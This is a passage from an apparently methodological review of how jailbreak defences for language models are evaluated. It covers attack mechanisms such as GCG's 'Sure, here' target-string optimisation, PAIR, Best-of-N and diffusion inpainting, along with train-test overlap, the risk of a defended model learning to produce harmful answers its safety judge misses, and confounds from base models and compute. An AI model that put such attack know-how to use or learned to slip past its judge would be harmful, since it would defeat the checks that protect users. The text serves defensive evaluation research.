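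They also report no check for overlap between those behaviours and JailbreakBench. At most 27 of the 100 test behaviours come directly from HarmBench or the competition. If DAT resisted all 27 only because of overlap, its best-of-all ASR on Llama 3 8B would otherwise have been 63% instead of 36%. That upper limit is still lower than MixAT's 77%. Including the 18 AdvBench behaviours would raise the limit to 81%, but this assumes that DAT resisted all 45 inherited behaviours only because of overlap, which is hard to believe.

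The other defences in the same comparison make that explanation even less likely. CAT also trains on HarmBench behaviours, and its best-of-all ASR was 88%. LAT's training requests derive from AdvBench, and its ASR was 94%. Training on similar requests evidently gave these two models little protection against unfamiliar wording.

### The same attack

R2D2 was trained on GCG prompts, and its results suggest that it learned to recognise them. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, GCG broke R2D2 on 7.8% of behaviours, while the same requests with no attack succeeded on 16.5%, so adding an optimised string made a harmful request less likely to work. On Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no such training, GCG raised the attack success rate from 57.8% to 88.7%. R2D2 had probably learned to refuse prompts containing strings of odd tokens.

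What R2D2 learned didn't carry over to PAIR, which uses prompts in ordinary English and still succeeded against the model on most behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that robustness to many attacks may require training on several different ones. The imbalance was smaller when Sheshadri and colleagues applied R2D2 to a different base model, Llama 2 7B Chat. The ASR fell from 16.8% to 0.7% under GCG, the attack used in training, and from 17.7% to 6.5% under PAIR.

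DAT is a harder case because it trains on prompts from a diffusion language model, and its largest lead over the other defences is under inpainting, the test attack that generates prompts the same way. One can defend this overlap as the purpose of adversarial training. Image researchers routinely train and test against the same set of pixel changes, which is accepted practice because the set defines the threat. If inpainting prompts represent the ordinary ways people might phrase a harmful request, a defence ought to train on them.

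The inpainting prompts are also varied, which makes it less likely that DAT memorised a few patterns. Hu and colleagues used sentence embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, to measure how similar each attack's prompts were to one another. Inpainting prompts had the lowest average cosine similarity of the three attacks, at 0.178.

However, varied prompts can still share patterns from the model that generated them. A diffusion model may produce certain lengths, phrasings or mistakes more often, and a defence could learn to refuse based on those cues, as R2D2 seems to have done with odd tokens. The competing defences had no chance to learn the diffusion model's cues. Hu and colleagues motivate DAT with two simple exploits, rewriting a request in the past tense and translating it, but they test neither. Of the attacks they test, PAIR is the closest to a natural-language attack from a different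 source.

| Model and method | Inpainting | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 88% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT-GCG | 77% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 32% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, CAT | 92% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MixAT-GCG | 75% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 14% | 0% |

DAT's lead over CAT on Llama shrinks from 56 points under inpainting to 5 under PAIR, partly because PAIR breaks CAT on only 13% of behaviours, which leaves little room for improvement. On Qwen, PAIR never succeeded against DAT, so some of the benefit seems to transfer. But MixAT does about as well as DAT under PAIR, and slightly better on Llama. These results support the claim that DAT resists diffusion prompts far better than its competitors. Showing that it closes the gap to natural language in general would require a test with past-tense requests, translations or some other source of rewording.

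### The same target string

GCG doesn't search for harmful content directly. It searches for a prompt that makes the model likely to begin its answer with a fixed target string, in the hope that the model will then continue. Test sets supply these strings, and Beyer and colleagues note that nearly all of them begin "Sure, here". If $t_1, \dots, t_T$ are the tokens of the target, the attack tries to reduce the average loss

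$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}).$$

The harmful answers used in robustness training often begin with the same phrase. CAT and LAT explicitly train a model to make such answers less likely, so they can teach it to avoid the phrase as well as the harmful content.

Beyer and colleagues tested for this side effect with a harmless request for a blog post about using a software library to train a language model. They measured each model's loss on an answer beginning "Sure, here's a blog post". The circuit-breaker, CAT and LAT models had extremely high losses. For scale, a loss of 10 on a single token corresponds to a probability of about 0.005%. Beyer and colleagues write that the losses were probably high because the training data contained similar affirmative answers.

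This can blunt an attack without making the model much safer. Let $o$ be a possible opening of the answer. The total probability of a harmful answer is

$$p(\text{harm}\mid x)=\sum_{o} p(o\mid x)\;p(\text{harm}\mid x,o).$$

GCG optimizes only for the opening in its target string. If training makes "Sure, here" very unlikely but leaves other openings alone, GCG may use up its search budget on a phrase the model now rarely produces, when a plainer opening would have led to the same harmful answer. The measured ASR then falls, although the total probability of a harmful answer across all openings may hardly change.

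R2D2's results fit this account. AutoDAN, which searches differently from GCG but also optimises for the target string, broke R2D2 on 21.1% of behaviours, compared with 93.4% for Mistral 7B Instruct. PAIR relies much less on the target string, and its ASR was only about ten percentage points lower on R2D2 than on Mistral. R2D2's robustness therefore seems to extend to other attacks that optimise for the target string.

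Target strings can't explain all of these results, though. CAT and LAT had the same high losses, yet Best-of-N, which uses no target string, broke neither of them on any behaviour when Hu and colleagues tested the Llama 3 8B versions. Best-of-N succeeded far more often than GCG against circuit breakers, but those two attacks also had very different budgets. The blog-post test used one request and one phrase, so it shows that these models avoid the opening but doesn't measure how much that lowers ASR.

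A direct measurement would involve running GCG twice on each defence with the same budget, once with the standard targets and once with openings that the defended model uses naturally. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which targets adapted to the model made attacks stronger. Prefilling tests need the same care. Zou and colleagues began every answer with a generic sentence such as "Sure, here's" and acknowledge that a more specific one can work better. A low ASR with the generic sentence may partly reflect training on similar sentences.

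### The same over-refusal prompts

The retain set for circuit breakers included XSTest, so training directly rewarded the model for responding to these harmless prompts as it had before. The circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B then complied with slightly more of the prompts than the original model, while the adversarially trained versions complied with about 50 fewer.

Hu and colleagues include circuit breakers' XSTest score in their table but warn that it probably reflects training performance and isn't comparable with the other scores. Circuit breakers raised refusal rates on both WildChat and OR-Bench, whose prompts were outside the training set, which supports the warning. Circuit breakers appear to be the least restrictive defence on XSTest, and they may be less restrictive than CAT or LAT, but this score isn't good evidence of that.

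Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the retain set but avoided contamination in the original paper by measuring over-refusal on WildChat. The contamination arose later, when other researchers ran XSTest, the standard over-refusal test, on the published model. Anyone who reuses a published model has to check its retain set, as well as its harmful data, for overlap with the test suites.

The most informative remedy is to retrain circuit breakers without XSTest, which lowered compliance on both base models in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. Holding out some XSTest prompts, as the ReFAT paper did, takes less work. But XSTest has only ten types of prompt, so a random split would leave every type in both halves. A model could learn that killing a computer process is harmless and do well on held-out prompts of that type, but still refuse harmless requests of types XSTest doesn't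 contain.

### The same judge

Reinforcement learning makes this overlap especially risky because it rewards the model for whatever the judge accepts. DACE's reward comes from Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that Yu and colleagues also use to judge their in-distribution safety tests. The defender can earn the reward by giving fewer harmful answers or by giving harmful answers that Qwen3Guard fails to recognise.

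Suppose 20% of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them and never flags a harmless one. The measured ASR is then 18%. If training leaves the share of harmful answers at 20% but changes their style so that the judge catches only 45% of them, the measured ASR halves to 9%, even though the model is no less harmful.

Yu and colleagues reduce this risk in two ways. First, their reward also counts outputs that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial" as harmful, which discourages borderline answers. Second, they use GPT-4o as an independent judge in tests with unfamiliar attackers, and those results are the better evidence of DACE's robustness. They don't measure how much using the same judge in training and testing inflated the in-distribution results, because the attacks changed along with the judge. Scoring the same answers with both judges, and having people review the disagreements,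 would separate the effect of the judge from that of the attacks.

DAT has a milder form of the same overlap. Hu and colleagues used StrongREJECT both to select the diffusion prompts that drew the most harmful answers and to judge the final tests. They never used its scores to reward the defended model, so training did not directly push the model to exploit the judge's errors. But if StrongREJECT misses some kind of harmful answer, prompts that lead to it are less likely to enter the training set, and the final tests will miss it too. The tests would also miss such answers from the competing defences, but StrongREJECT did not filter their training data, so the overlap could even put DAT at a disadvantage if a better judge scored the tests.

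Some benchmark designers have tried to keep methods from being optimised against the judge that scores them. HarmBench provides one classifier for development and another for the final test, after Mazeika and colleagues found several earlier papers that evaluated a method on the same metric it had optimised. Chao and colleagues don't allow submissions to JailbreakBench to use its judge, and they reserve the right to inspect submitted attacks for false positives. A separate judge removes the direct incentive to exploit the final judge's errors, but judges tend to make mistakes on the same answers, so a model trained to exploit one judge's errors may also be scored wrongly by the other.

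### Finding and repairing overlap

The simplest check compares wording. Zou and colleagues removed any training example with a BLEU score above 0.3 against a standard HarmBench behaviour. BLEU, a machine translation metric, measures how many runs of one to four words two texts share. In its basic form, the score is zero if they share no run of four words. "Explain how to bake bread at home" and "What are the steps for making a loaf?" would therefore score zero. The filter catches copies and light edits but misses paraphrases and translations. It also checks only the test set it was run against, so the training data may still overlap with the 55 behaviours original to JailbreakBench.

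Comparing sentence embeddings can catch paraphrases. Sheshadri and colleagues used embeddings to group similar training requests, and the same calculation could compare training requests with test behaviours. But embeddings respond strongly to topic, so requests that a model should treat differently may have similar embeddings. JailbreakBench, for example, pairs each harmful behaviour with a harmless one on the same subject. In one pair, the harmful request is for a business plan for a fake charity, and the harmless one is for a description of businesses that have abused charitable donations. Depending on where the similarity cut-off is set, filtering would remove useful harmless examples or keep real duplicates, so someone has to read the cases near the cut-off.

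Splitting a dataset before training prevents exact reuse, and Beyer and colleagues recommend that every new dataset come with fixed, disjoint splits. They also observe that many papers test on small subsets and document the selection poorly or not at all, so readers cannot check for overlap. Even with a clean split, both halves have the same authors, format and repetitive phrasing, which a defence can also learn. Holding out whole categories of harm is a harder test than holding out random requests.

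JailbreakBench labels each behaviour with its source, so a researcher can also report the ASR separately for the 45 inherited behaviours and the 55 new ones with no extra work. Comparing the two groups requires the undefended model's results because the groups aren't equally difficult. In tests by Chao and colleagues, PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on about 82% of the inherited behaviours and 58% of the new ones, a gap they attribute to an uneven mix of categories. If a defence brought both groups down to 30%, the ASR would have fallen by 52 points on the inherited behaviours and 28 on the new ones, despite the equal final rates. Because the groups are small, a difference of up to about 18 points between them could be chance at an ASR of 30%.

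None of these checks detects whether training and testing use the same attack. The test also has to include an attack family that the defence never trained on and that differs substantially from those it did. AutoDAN is a weak held-out test for a defence trained on GCG, because both aim for the same target strings. PAIR or Best-of-N would be more informative. For DAT, the held-out attack should use prompts that don't come from a diffusion model.

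Published tests also lose value over time, because later developers can train on them. Chao and colleagues suggest JailbreakBench's public collection of successful jailbreaks as a starting dataset for adversarial training. That is a sensible use, but the same prompts can't then be used to test the resulting model. Beyer and colleagues propose releasing a new held-out set regularly, for example every quarter. Developers can't train on a new set's exact requests until it is public, though it may keep the old format and target strings. A 20% ASR on one quarter's set also isn't comparable with 20% on the next, so researchers would have to rerun the older defences each time.

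## The base model as a confound

Two defences can be tested with the same attacks and judge, and with no overlap between training and test data, but still start from different models. In tests by Zou and colleagues, harmful requests with no attack succeeded on 57.8% of behaviours for Mistral 7B Instruct and 12.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, so a defence has much less harmful behaviour to remove from Llama 3.

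### What a base model brings

The most obvious difference between base models is their earlier refusal training, but one number can't describe it, because which model is the easier starting point depends on the attack. Hu and colleagues found that, before any robustness training, GCG broke Qwen2.5 14B on 92% of behaviours and Llama 3 8B on 39%. When they sampled many responses to the unaltered requests instead, Qwen was slightly safer, at 27% against Llama's 33%.

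A model can also fail to cause harm because it lacks the ability. Mazeika and colleagues found that attack success rate (ASR) on copyright requests was higher for the largest models, probably because smaller ones can't reproduce the text. For the same reason, *MixAT* leaves copyright requests out of its tests. A base model that follows instructions poorly may also misread a disguised request that a better one would understand and answer.

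The base model's tokenizer determines which pieces of text GCG can swap in, and its embeddings determine the effect of a perturbation of a given size. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore scaled CAT's perturbations to the average size of each model's embeddings, but they still used different multiples: 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, 0.075 for Zephyr, and 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2. This makes "the same settings" hard to define for CAT across base models. The chat template also comes with the base model, and using the wrong one in an evaluation can change the result.

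### Released checkpoints in one table

Many tables rank released checkpoints because downloading a trained model takes far less work than repeating its training. For example, despite its name, the Zephyr 7B + R2D2 checkpoint started from the Mistral 7B base model and had supervised fine-tuning but not the preference training that Zephyr 7B also had. Neither Zephyr 7B nor Mistral 7B Instruct is the same model without R2D2's adversarial training, so comparing the checkpoint with either one does not isolate that training's effect.

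Papers have nevertheless compared it with both, as well as with Llama 2 Chat. Zou et al. put it in the Mistral 7B Instruct columns and note that it had only supervised fine-tuning. Xhonneux et al. and *MixAT* group it with Zephyr.

Zou and colleagues' table suggests that R2D2 cut PAIR's ASR by about 10 points, from 69.5% to 59.9%. The same comparison in *MixAT* suggests a cut of 90 points, from 97.5% to 7.5%. The untreated models' ASRs differ by 28 points, which explains only part of the roughly 80-point gap between these reductions. The rest comes from differences in R2D2's own ASR, so the two tests must have differed in more than the reference model. Neither comparison isolates the effect of R2D2's training.

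Relying on released checkpoints also limits which base models a paper can cover. Hu and colleagues trained CAT and DAT themselves but downloaded checkpoints for LAT, circuit breakers and MixAT-GCG. They had LAT and circuit-breaker checkpoints only for Llama 3, so their Qwen results include neither method. They therefore show DAT's lead over those two methods on only one base model.

### Final ASR, absolute reduction and proportional reduction

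When base models have different ASRs before training, one option is to compare how much each method changed the ASR of its base model. Let $b$ be the ASR of the untreated model and $a$ the ASR after training. The absolute reduction is $b-a$, and the proportional reduction is $(b-a)/b$. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses the absolute reduction to measure how well a defence chosen for one model works on another. The following figures come from Hu and colleagues' results under GCG.

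| Base and method | Untreated ASR | Final ASR | Absolute reduction | Proportional reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 39% | 4% | 35 points | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT-GCG | 39% | 4% | 35 points | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 39% | 8% | 31 points | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, CAT | 92% | 9% | 83 points | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MixAT-GCG | 92% | 5% | 87 points | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 92% | 5% | 87 points | 95% |

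CAT had a lower final ASR on Llama, but its absolute reduction in ASR was more than twice as large on Qwen, and its proportional reduction was the same on both. If one paper had tested CAT only on Llama and another had tested DAT only on Qwen, CAT would have looked better by one point on final ASR, while DAT would have looked better on both absolute and proportional reduction.

Final ASR is the right measure for someone choosing a model to deploy, but using it to compare methods gives each one credit for whatever safety its base model already had. Absolute reduction has the opposite bias, because a safer base model leaves less room for improvement. No method could reduce GCG's success rate on this Llama model by more than 39 points, so less safe base models dominate any average of absolute reductions.

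Proportional reduction corrects for the starting point but becomes unstable when that point is near zero. In tests by Fu and Wang, CAT raised the ASR of GCQ, another token-search attack, from 5.6% to 8.0% on Llama 2 7B. This 2.4-point increase is a proportional reduction of −43%. Equal proportional reductions may also not be equally hard to achieve, since the 39 behaviours that GCG elicited from Llama had already persisted despite that model's safety training.

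When attack success rates are near 100%, which base model CAT appears to help more depends on whether one counts successful or failed attacks. Under inpainting, CAT reduced the attack success rate from 98% to 88% on Llama and from 99% to 92% on Qwen, a larger proportional reduction on Llama (10% against 7%). But the share of behaviours that resisted the attack grew sixfold on Llama, from 2% to 12%, and eightfold on Qwen, from 1% to 8%. Those increases start from two behaviours on Llama and one on Qwen, so I would put little weight on either ratio.

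An attack that succeeds almost every time can also hide a difference between base models. Best-of-N broke the untreated Llama on 99% of behaviours and the untreated Qwen on 98%, although GCG's success rates on the two models were far apart. After CAT, Best-of-N's success rate was 0% on Llama and 11% on Qwen.

When the methods share a base model, $b$ is fixed, so a lower final ASR always means a larger absolute and proportional reduction, and all three measures rank the methods identically. The choice of measure can change the ranking only when the base models differ.

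### Interactions between method and base

Sharing one base settles the ranking for that base only. A method and a base model interact when the difference between two methods depends on which base they modify. For methods A and B, bases 1 and 2, and any score $m$, the size of the interaction is

$$I=(m_{A,1}-m_{B,1})-(m_{A,2}-m_{B,2}).$$

If $I$ is zero, the gap between the methods is the same on both bases. Otherwise, one method may lead by more on one base, or the order may reverse.

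In Hu and colleagues' over-refusal tests, for example, MixAT-GCG lowered XSTest compliance by 0.204 on Llama and 0.360 on Qwen, while CAT lowered it by 0.196 and 0.204. MixAT-GCG therefore answered two fewer of the 250 harmless prompts than CAT on Llama but 39 fewer on Qwen, an interaction of 0.148, or 37 prompts. Someone who had seen only the Llama results would have concluded that the two methods increased over-refusal by about the same amount.

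The developers' own tests show a weaker effect. In *MixAT*, MixAT-GCG's compliance was 0.8 points below CAT's on Llama and 5.6 points below on Qwen, so the gap between the methods differed by 4.8 points across the two base models, rather than 14.8. The two teams trained separate CAT models, and they must have run or scored XSTest differently, since the untreated Llama complied with 98.0% of prompts in one paper and 66.0% in the other. The effect has the same direction in both papers, but its size is quite uncertain.

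DAT's cost also rose, from 0.196 on Llama to 0.284 on Qwen, but the base model may not be the reason. Hu and colleagues raised DAT's inner attack steps from 20 to 40 on Qwen and lowered its retain weight from 0.45 to 0.25. Both changes would tend to make a model refuse more. They kept CAT's steps and retain weight the same on both bases, and its cost barely changed.

Whether a method and a base model interact can depend on the scale used to measure the method's effect. Compared with the untreated model, CAT reduced GCG's attack success rate (ASR) by 90% on both Llama and Qwen, which suggests no interaction. But it reduced the odds of success, $\mathrm{ASR}/(1-\mathrm{ASR})$, by a factor of 15 on Llama and 116 on Qwen. A change in which method performs better is more convincing evidence of an interaction, because it appears on both scales. Under GCG, CAT beat DAT by four behaviours on Llama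 and lost by four on Qwen, though gaps that small on 100 behaviours could easily be chance.

### Whether rankings hold across bases

Fu and Wang's April 2026 study is a better test because it applied CAT and ER-CAT (the version with a penalty on uneven embeddings) to six chat models and also reported results for the untreated models. They tried each jailbreak prompt five times and averaged the results. Answer quality is again the win rate against a reference model.

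| Base | GCG ASR, untreated | GCG ASR, CAT | GCG ASR, ER-CAT | Quality, untreated | Quality, CAT | Quality, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
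| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

The ranking of CAT and ER-CAT changes with the base model. CAT has the lower ASR on Vicuna and, narrowly, on Mistral, while ER-CAT has the lower ASR on the other four. The six bases split the same way under PAIR. CAT's proportional reduction in ASR under GCG also varies by base and is 90% on Mistral but 42% on Llama 2. Llama 2 was the second-safest model before CAT and the least safe after it.

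On all six bases, though, the method with the lower GCG success rate also gave worse answers. The reversals may therefore reflect different positions on a trade-off between robustness and quality, with CAT giving up more quality for robustness than ER-CAT on Vicuna and Mistral and less on the other four. CAT's 90% reduction on Mistral is less impressive given that answer quality fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. On Qwen, which started with almost the same quality, it fell only to 77.1%. Fu and Wang would have to tune both methods to the same answer quality on each base to find out which is better there.

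Vicuna and Llama 2 are an especially useful pair to compare because this version of Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2. The two share their pretraining, tokenizer and size, but differ in how their developers turned them into chat models. This difference was enough to reverse the order of CAT and ER-CAT. Vicuna also had twice Llama 2's ASR before CAT, but about half of it afterwards. A study that describes its base only as "a 7B Llama" leaves out the chat tuning, which can change how methods rank. Fu and Wang's list of models includes Llama 3 8B, but their results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

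Another reversal appears in *MixAT*, which retrained CAT and LAT on three base models. The LAT version in this comparison uses a KL penalty on the retain set.

| Base | Best-of-all ASR, CAT | Best-of-all ASR, LAT | XSTest compliance, CAT | XSTest compliance, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 67.5% | 97.5% | 50.0% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.5% | 67.5% | 48.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.5% | 75.0% | 52.4% | 78.8% |

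LAT does worse than CAT on Zephyr and better on Llama and Qwen. But the Zephyr result is at a very different compliance level, and *MixAT* reports that LAT was difficult to tune on that model. On Llama, LAT beats CAT on both measures in the table, but its ARC-Easy score fell from 79.1% to 57.9%. LAT looks clearly better only on Qwen, where its ARC-Easy score fell slightly. Each test used 40 behaviours, so the 15-point gap on Llama is a difference of six behaviours.

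### Size and family

Papers always report the size of the base model, but size may be one of its less informative properties. Mazeika and colleagues compared six model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found large differences in ASR between families. Within each family, ASRs were similar and robustness did not correlate with size. The models dated from 2023 and early 2024 and had their developers' ordinary safety training, so the result doesn't show how robustness training scales.

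In late 2026, Niloy and Rahaman revisited whether model size predicts robustness, using seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to have lower attack success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the p-value was 0.12. They conclude that size doesn't predict robustness, which is a stronger claim than seven models can support. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the study would probably miss a moderately strong relationship.

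The individual models are more informative than the correlation. Mistral 7B had an ASR of 62.0% and Qwen2.5 7B had 29.2%, a gap of 33 points at the same nominal size. Both 8B Llama models were safer than the 14B Phi-4 by two or three points.

The study also tested four training-free defences on two of the models. Having the model paraphrase each request before answering cut ASR from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B, but ASR rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral 7B. The increase is only two prompts out of 20, and the scores come from the faulty refusal-phrase judge. Still, paraphrasing showed no benefit on Mistral, which is a reason to test a defence on the model it will protect.

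### The minimum design

A comparison of methods needs to retrain every method on the same base models, drawn from more than one family, and include the untreated model in every block of results. If a method is missing a result for one base, its average covers a different set of bases from the other methods' averages, which reintroduces the confound. The bases should also differ in how much refusal training they have had, since the contrast between Vicuna and Llama 2 suggests that this matters even when the architecture is the same. Attributing a difference to size requires at least two sizes from one family, because a comparison such as Llama 3 8B with Qwen2.5 14B changes both size and family.

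The untreated model's scores must come from the same test, with the same system prompt, template, attacks and judge, because scores copied from another paper may differ for any of those reasons. For a method such as R2D2 that starts from a model without chat training, the matching control is that model after the same ordinary fine-tuning without the adversarial loss. Xhonneux and colleagues ran a control of this kind by training Gemma with CAPO without the attacks. Robustness didn't improve, so the fine-tuning alone can't explain CAPO's gains on that model.

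Researchers can then rank the methods within each base and check whether the order repeats. Two bases are a weak check, because two equally good methods would finish in the same order on both bases half the time by chance. With six bases, the same method would win on all six only about 3% of the time. When the order changes, the results for each base are more useful than their average, because a developer has to defend one particular model.

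## Matching compute, data and tuning effort

Researchers who rerun several training methods on the same base models still have to decide how much training each method gets. A method can outperform the others because it had more data, more compute or more careful tuning.

### What can be matched

| Quantity | What it counts | What can still differ when it is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | Distinct harmful prompts in training | How effective the prompts are, and how often training repeats each one |
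| Retain examples | Ordinary conversations in training | The weight and form of the retain loss |
| Weight updates | Times the optimiser changes the model | Batch size, and the work done before each update |
| Total compute | Every pass through any model, including the search for attacks | How efficiently the hardware runs those passes |
| Hyperparameter trials | Settings tried before choosing the reported ones | Good settings inherited from earlier papers |

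Matching methods on compute, data or tuning effort can create a mismatch in one of the others. Suppose three methods each make 1,000 updates, with eight harmful and eight ordinary examples per batch, and one unit of compute is a forward and backward pass on one example. Plain refusal training uses 16 units per update. The second method also takes ten gradient steps to attack each harmful example, which adds 80 units per update. The third searches over tokens, which takes 800 units per harmful example, or 6,400 per update.

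| Invented method | Units per update | Units for 1,000 updates | Updates for 96,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 16 | 16,000 | 6,000 |
| Ten-step embedding attack | 96 | 96,000 | 1,000 |
| Token search | 6,416 | 6,416,000 | 15 |

The third method uses 401 times as much compute as the first when both get the same number of updates. If compute is matched instead, the third method gets only 15 updates, probably too few to learn much, while refusal training gets 6,000 and may overfit. Matching updates suits a researcher who wants to know what the inner attack adds to each training step, while matching compute is more useful to a developer with a fixed compute budget. Saving each model at several points during training and plotting robustness against compute would give both of them the comparison they need.

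### What R2D2, CAT and LAT cost

Three papers report costs for more than one of these methods, in four different units. The last column divides R2D2's cost by CAT's.

| Source and unit | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | R2D2 ÷ CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues, passes in the whole run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | – | 708 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, seconds per update on one A100 | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | – | 490 |
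| Sheshadri and colleagues, passes relative to refusal training | 6,558 | 9 | 9 | 729 |
| He, Lin and colleagues, trillions of FLOPs per step | 3,750 | 185 | 167 | 20 |

The last row comes from *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), in which He, Lin and colleagues put all three methods on one scale with the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative, and used a version of R2D2 that reuses more of its earlier attacks. That probably explains much of the difference between the ratio of 20 and the others. On two smaller models the ratio was only 4 to 5.

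Numbers are roughly comparable within a row but not between rows. A pass count weights forward and backward passes equally, although a backward pass takes about twice the compute. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each R2D2 attack, and 10 forward and 10 backward passes for CAT, so R2D2 uses 128.5 times as many passes. The ratio falls to about 86 if each backward pass is counted twice.

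Pass counts also don't reflect how well the work runs in parallel. Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT used 729 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. GCG can test many candidate prompts at once, whereas each gradient step in LAT depends on the previous one.

Which method needs less compute can depend on whether compute is measured in passes or in training time. By Xhonneux and colleagues' totals, CAT used fewer than half as many passes as CAPO, their variant without a retain set. But both took 3.2 seconds per update, and CAT made 780 updates to CAPO's 360, so a full run would take about 42 minutes for CAT and 19 for CAPO. Their headline claim that continuous training needs 299 times less compute than R2D2 is based on CAPO's pass total, and the same calculation for CAT gives 708 times less.

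R2D2's compute requirement is also uncertain. At 1,567.8 seconds each, the 2,000 updates in Xhonneux and colleagues' table would take 871 hours on one A100. Mazeika and colleagues reported 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, even though their run included ordinary chat training, which CAT and LAT don't need because they start from chat models. The two estimates must assume different batches or implementations.

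The papers agree that R2D2 uses much more compute than CAT or LAT, which use about the same amount. In He, Lin and colleagues' tests, CAT used 10% more compute per step than LAT, even though it trained only 0.56% of the parameters and LAT trained all of them. Updating fewer weights saves little compute when the attack uses most of it, and the attack took about two thirds of LAT's total.

Using more compute didn't produce more robustness there. R2D2 used 22 times as much compute per step as LAT, but GCG fooled its classifier on 58% of examples, compared with 2% for LAT. He, Lin and colleagues note that more rounds might improve R2D2. An inner attack that uses less compute can also be good enough. Xhonneux and colleagues cut CAPO's inner attack from ten steps to one and got similar robustness, with a slightly worse trade-off against usefulness.

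### Tuning effort

Hyperparameter trials are easy to overlook because papers usually describe only the final run. Xhonneux and colleagues used at least 1,904 GPU-hours for all their experiments, including evaluation, while a single CAT run takes less than one GPU-hour. They still describe their hyperparameter search as limited, and expect that better settings alone would considerably improve the trade-off between robustness and usefulness. A later method that beats their published CAT models may therefore be beating an under-tuned baseline.

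Choosing the best of many trials lowers the reported ASR even if the method is no better. Suppose two methods produce ASRs that vary with their settings, following a roughly normal distribution with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of three trials would have an ASR of about 26% on average, and the best of 20 about 21%. A team that ran 20 trials of its own method and three of a rival's would report a lead of about five points on average from the extra trials alone.

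Giving each method the same number of tuning trials is a reasonable default, but it favours methods that have fewer settings to tune or whose good settings are already known. Failing to find good settings is also only weak evidence against a method. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's form of the away term in their own training and couldn't find settings that produced a robust and useful model, but Sheshadri and colleagues used the same form in LAT and produced robust and useful models.

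### How well DAT's comparison is matched

Hu and colleagues controlled their comparison of CAT and DAT more carefully than most, matching weight updates, optimiser settings and changes to the loss. If only DAT had received the loss changes, its lead could have come from a better loss.

They also report tuning every setting on CAT and carrying it over to DAT, but the settings they list are not all the same.

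| Setting | CAT, Llama 3 8B | DAT, Llama 3 8B | CAT, Qwen2.5 14B | DAT, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Inner attack steps | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Retain weight | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

DAT evidently had some tuning of its own after the transfer. Hu and colleagues used proxy tests to choose which models to evaluate in full, but they do not report how many candidates they considered for either method, so the tuning effort may not have been equal.

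CAT's batches were twice as large as DAT's, so it processed twice as many examples over the same number of updates. On Llama, where both methods used 20 attack steps, CAT therefore spent about twice as much compute on inner attacks. On Qwen, DAT's extra attack steps offset its smaller batch. DAT therefore did not use more compute than CAT within the training loop on either model.

Its extra work came before training. To obtain 1,600 training prompts, it generated 1,000 candidates for each of 100 behaviours, then filtered these 100,000 prompts using an answer from the target model and a verdict from a judge for each one.

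A rough estimate suggests that generating the 100,000 candidates took more compute than the training itself. On Llama, DAT went through its 1,600 prompts six times, with 20 attack steps and one update each time. If every step scores both a harmful response and a refusal, the training is equivalent to about 1.2 million forward passes. Generation exceeds that if each candidate takes more than 12 passes of similar length, and diffusion language models usually take many more.

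Counting updates leaves out all of this compute. The omission is less serious for a developer who trains many models, because the candidates don't depend on the target model and only the filtering has to be repeated for each one. It matters more for the claim that DAT is the better method, since the same compute could have been used to train CAT for longer or to generate more prompts for it with an ordinary language model.

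#### The two data controls

Inpainting's ASR fell from 54% to 22% when DAT trained on 16 diffusion prompts per behaviour instead of one, so a single prompt doesn't give the whole benefit. If Hu and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed here too, longer training can't explain the drop. The main DAT model also had 16 prompts per behaviour but an ASR of 32%, so its settings must have differed, and the 54% and 22% figures are best compared only with each other.

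The other control compared training on the 16 most effective candidates with training on the 16 least effective, which gave 78% and 39% robustness to inpainting at equal compliance. The number of prompts can't explain that gap, because a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%, more than the 16 least effective did. The compute used to generate prompts can't explain it either, because both sets came from the same 1,000 candidates.

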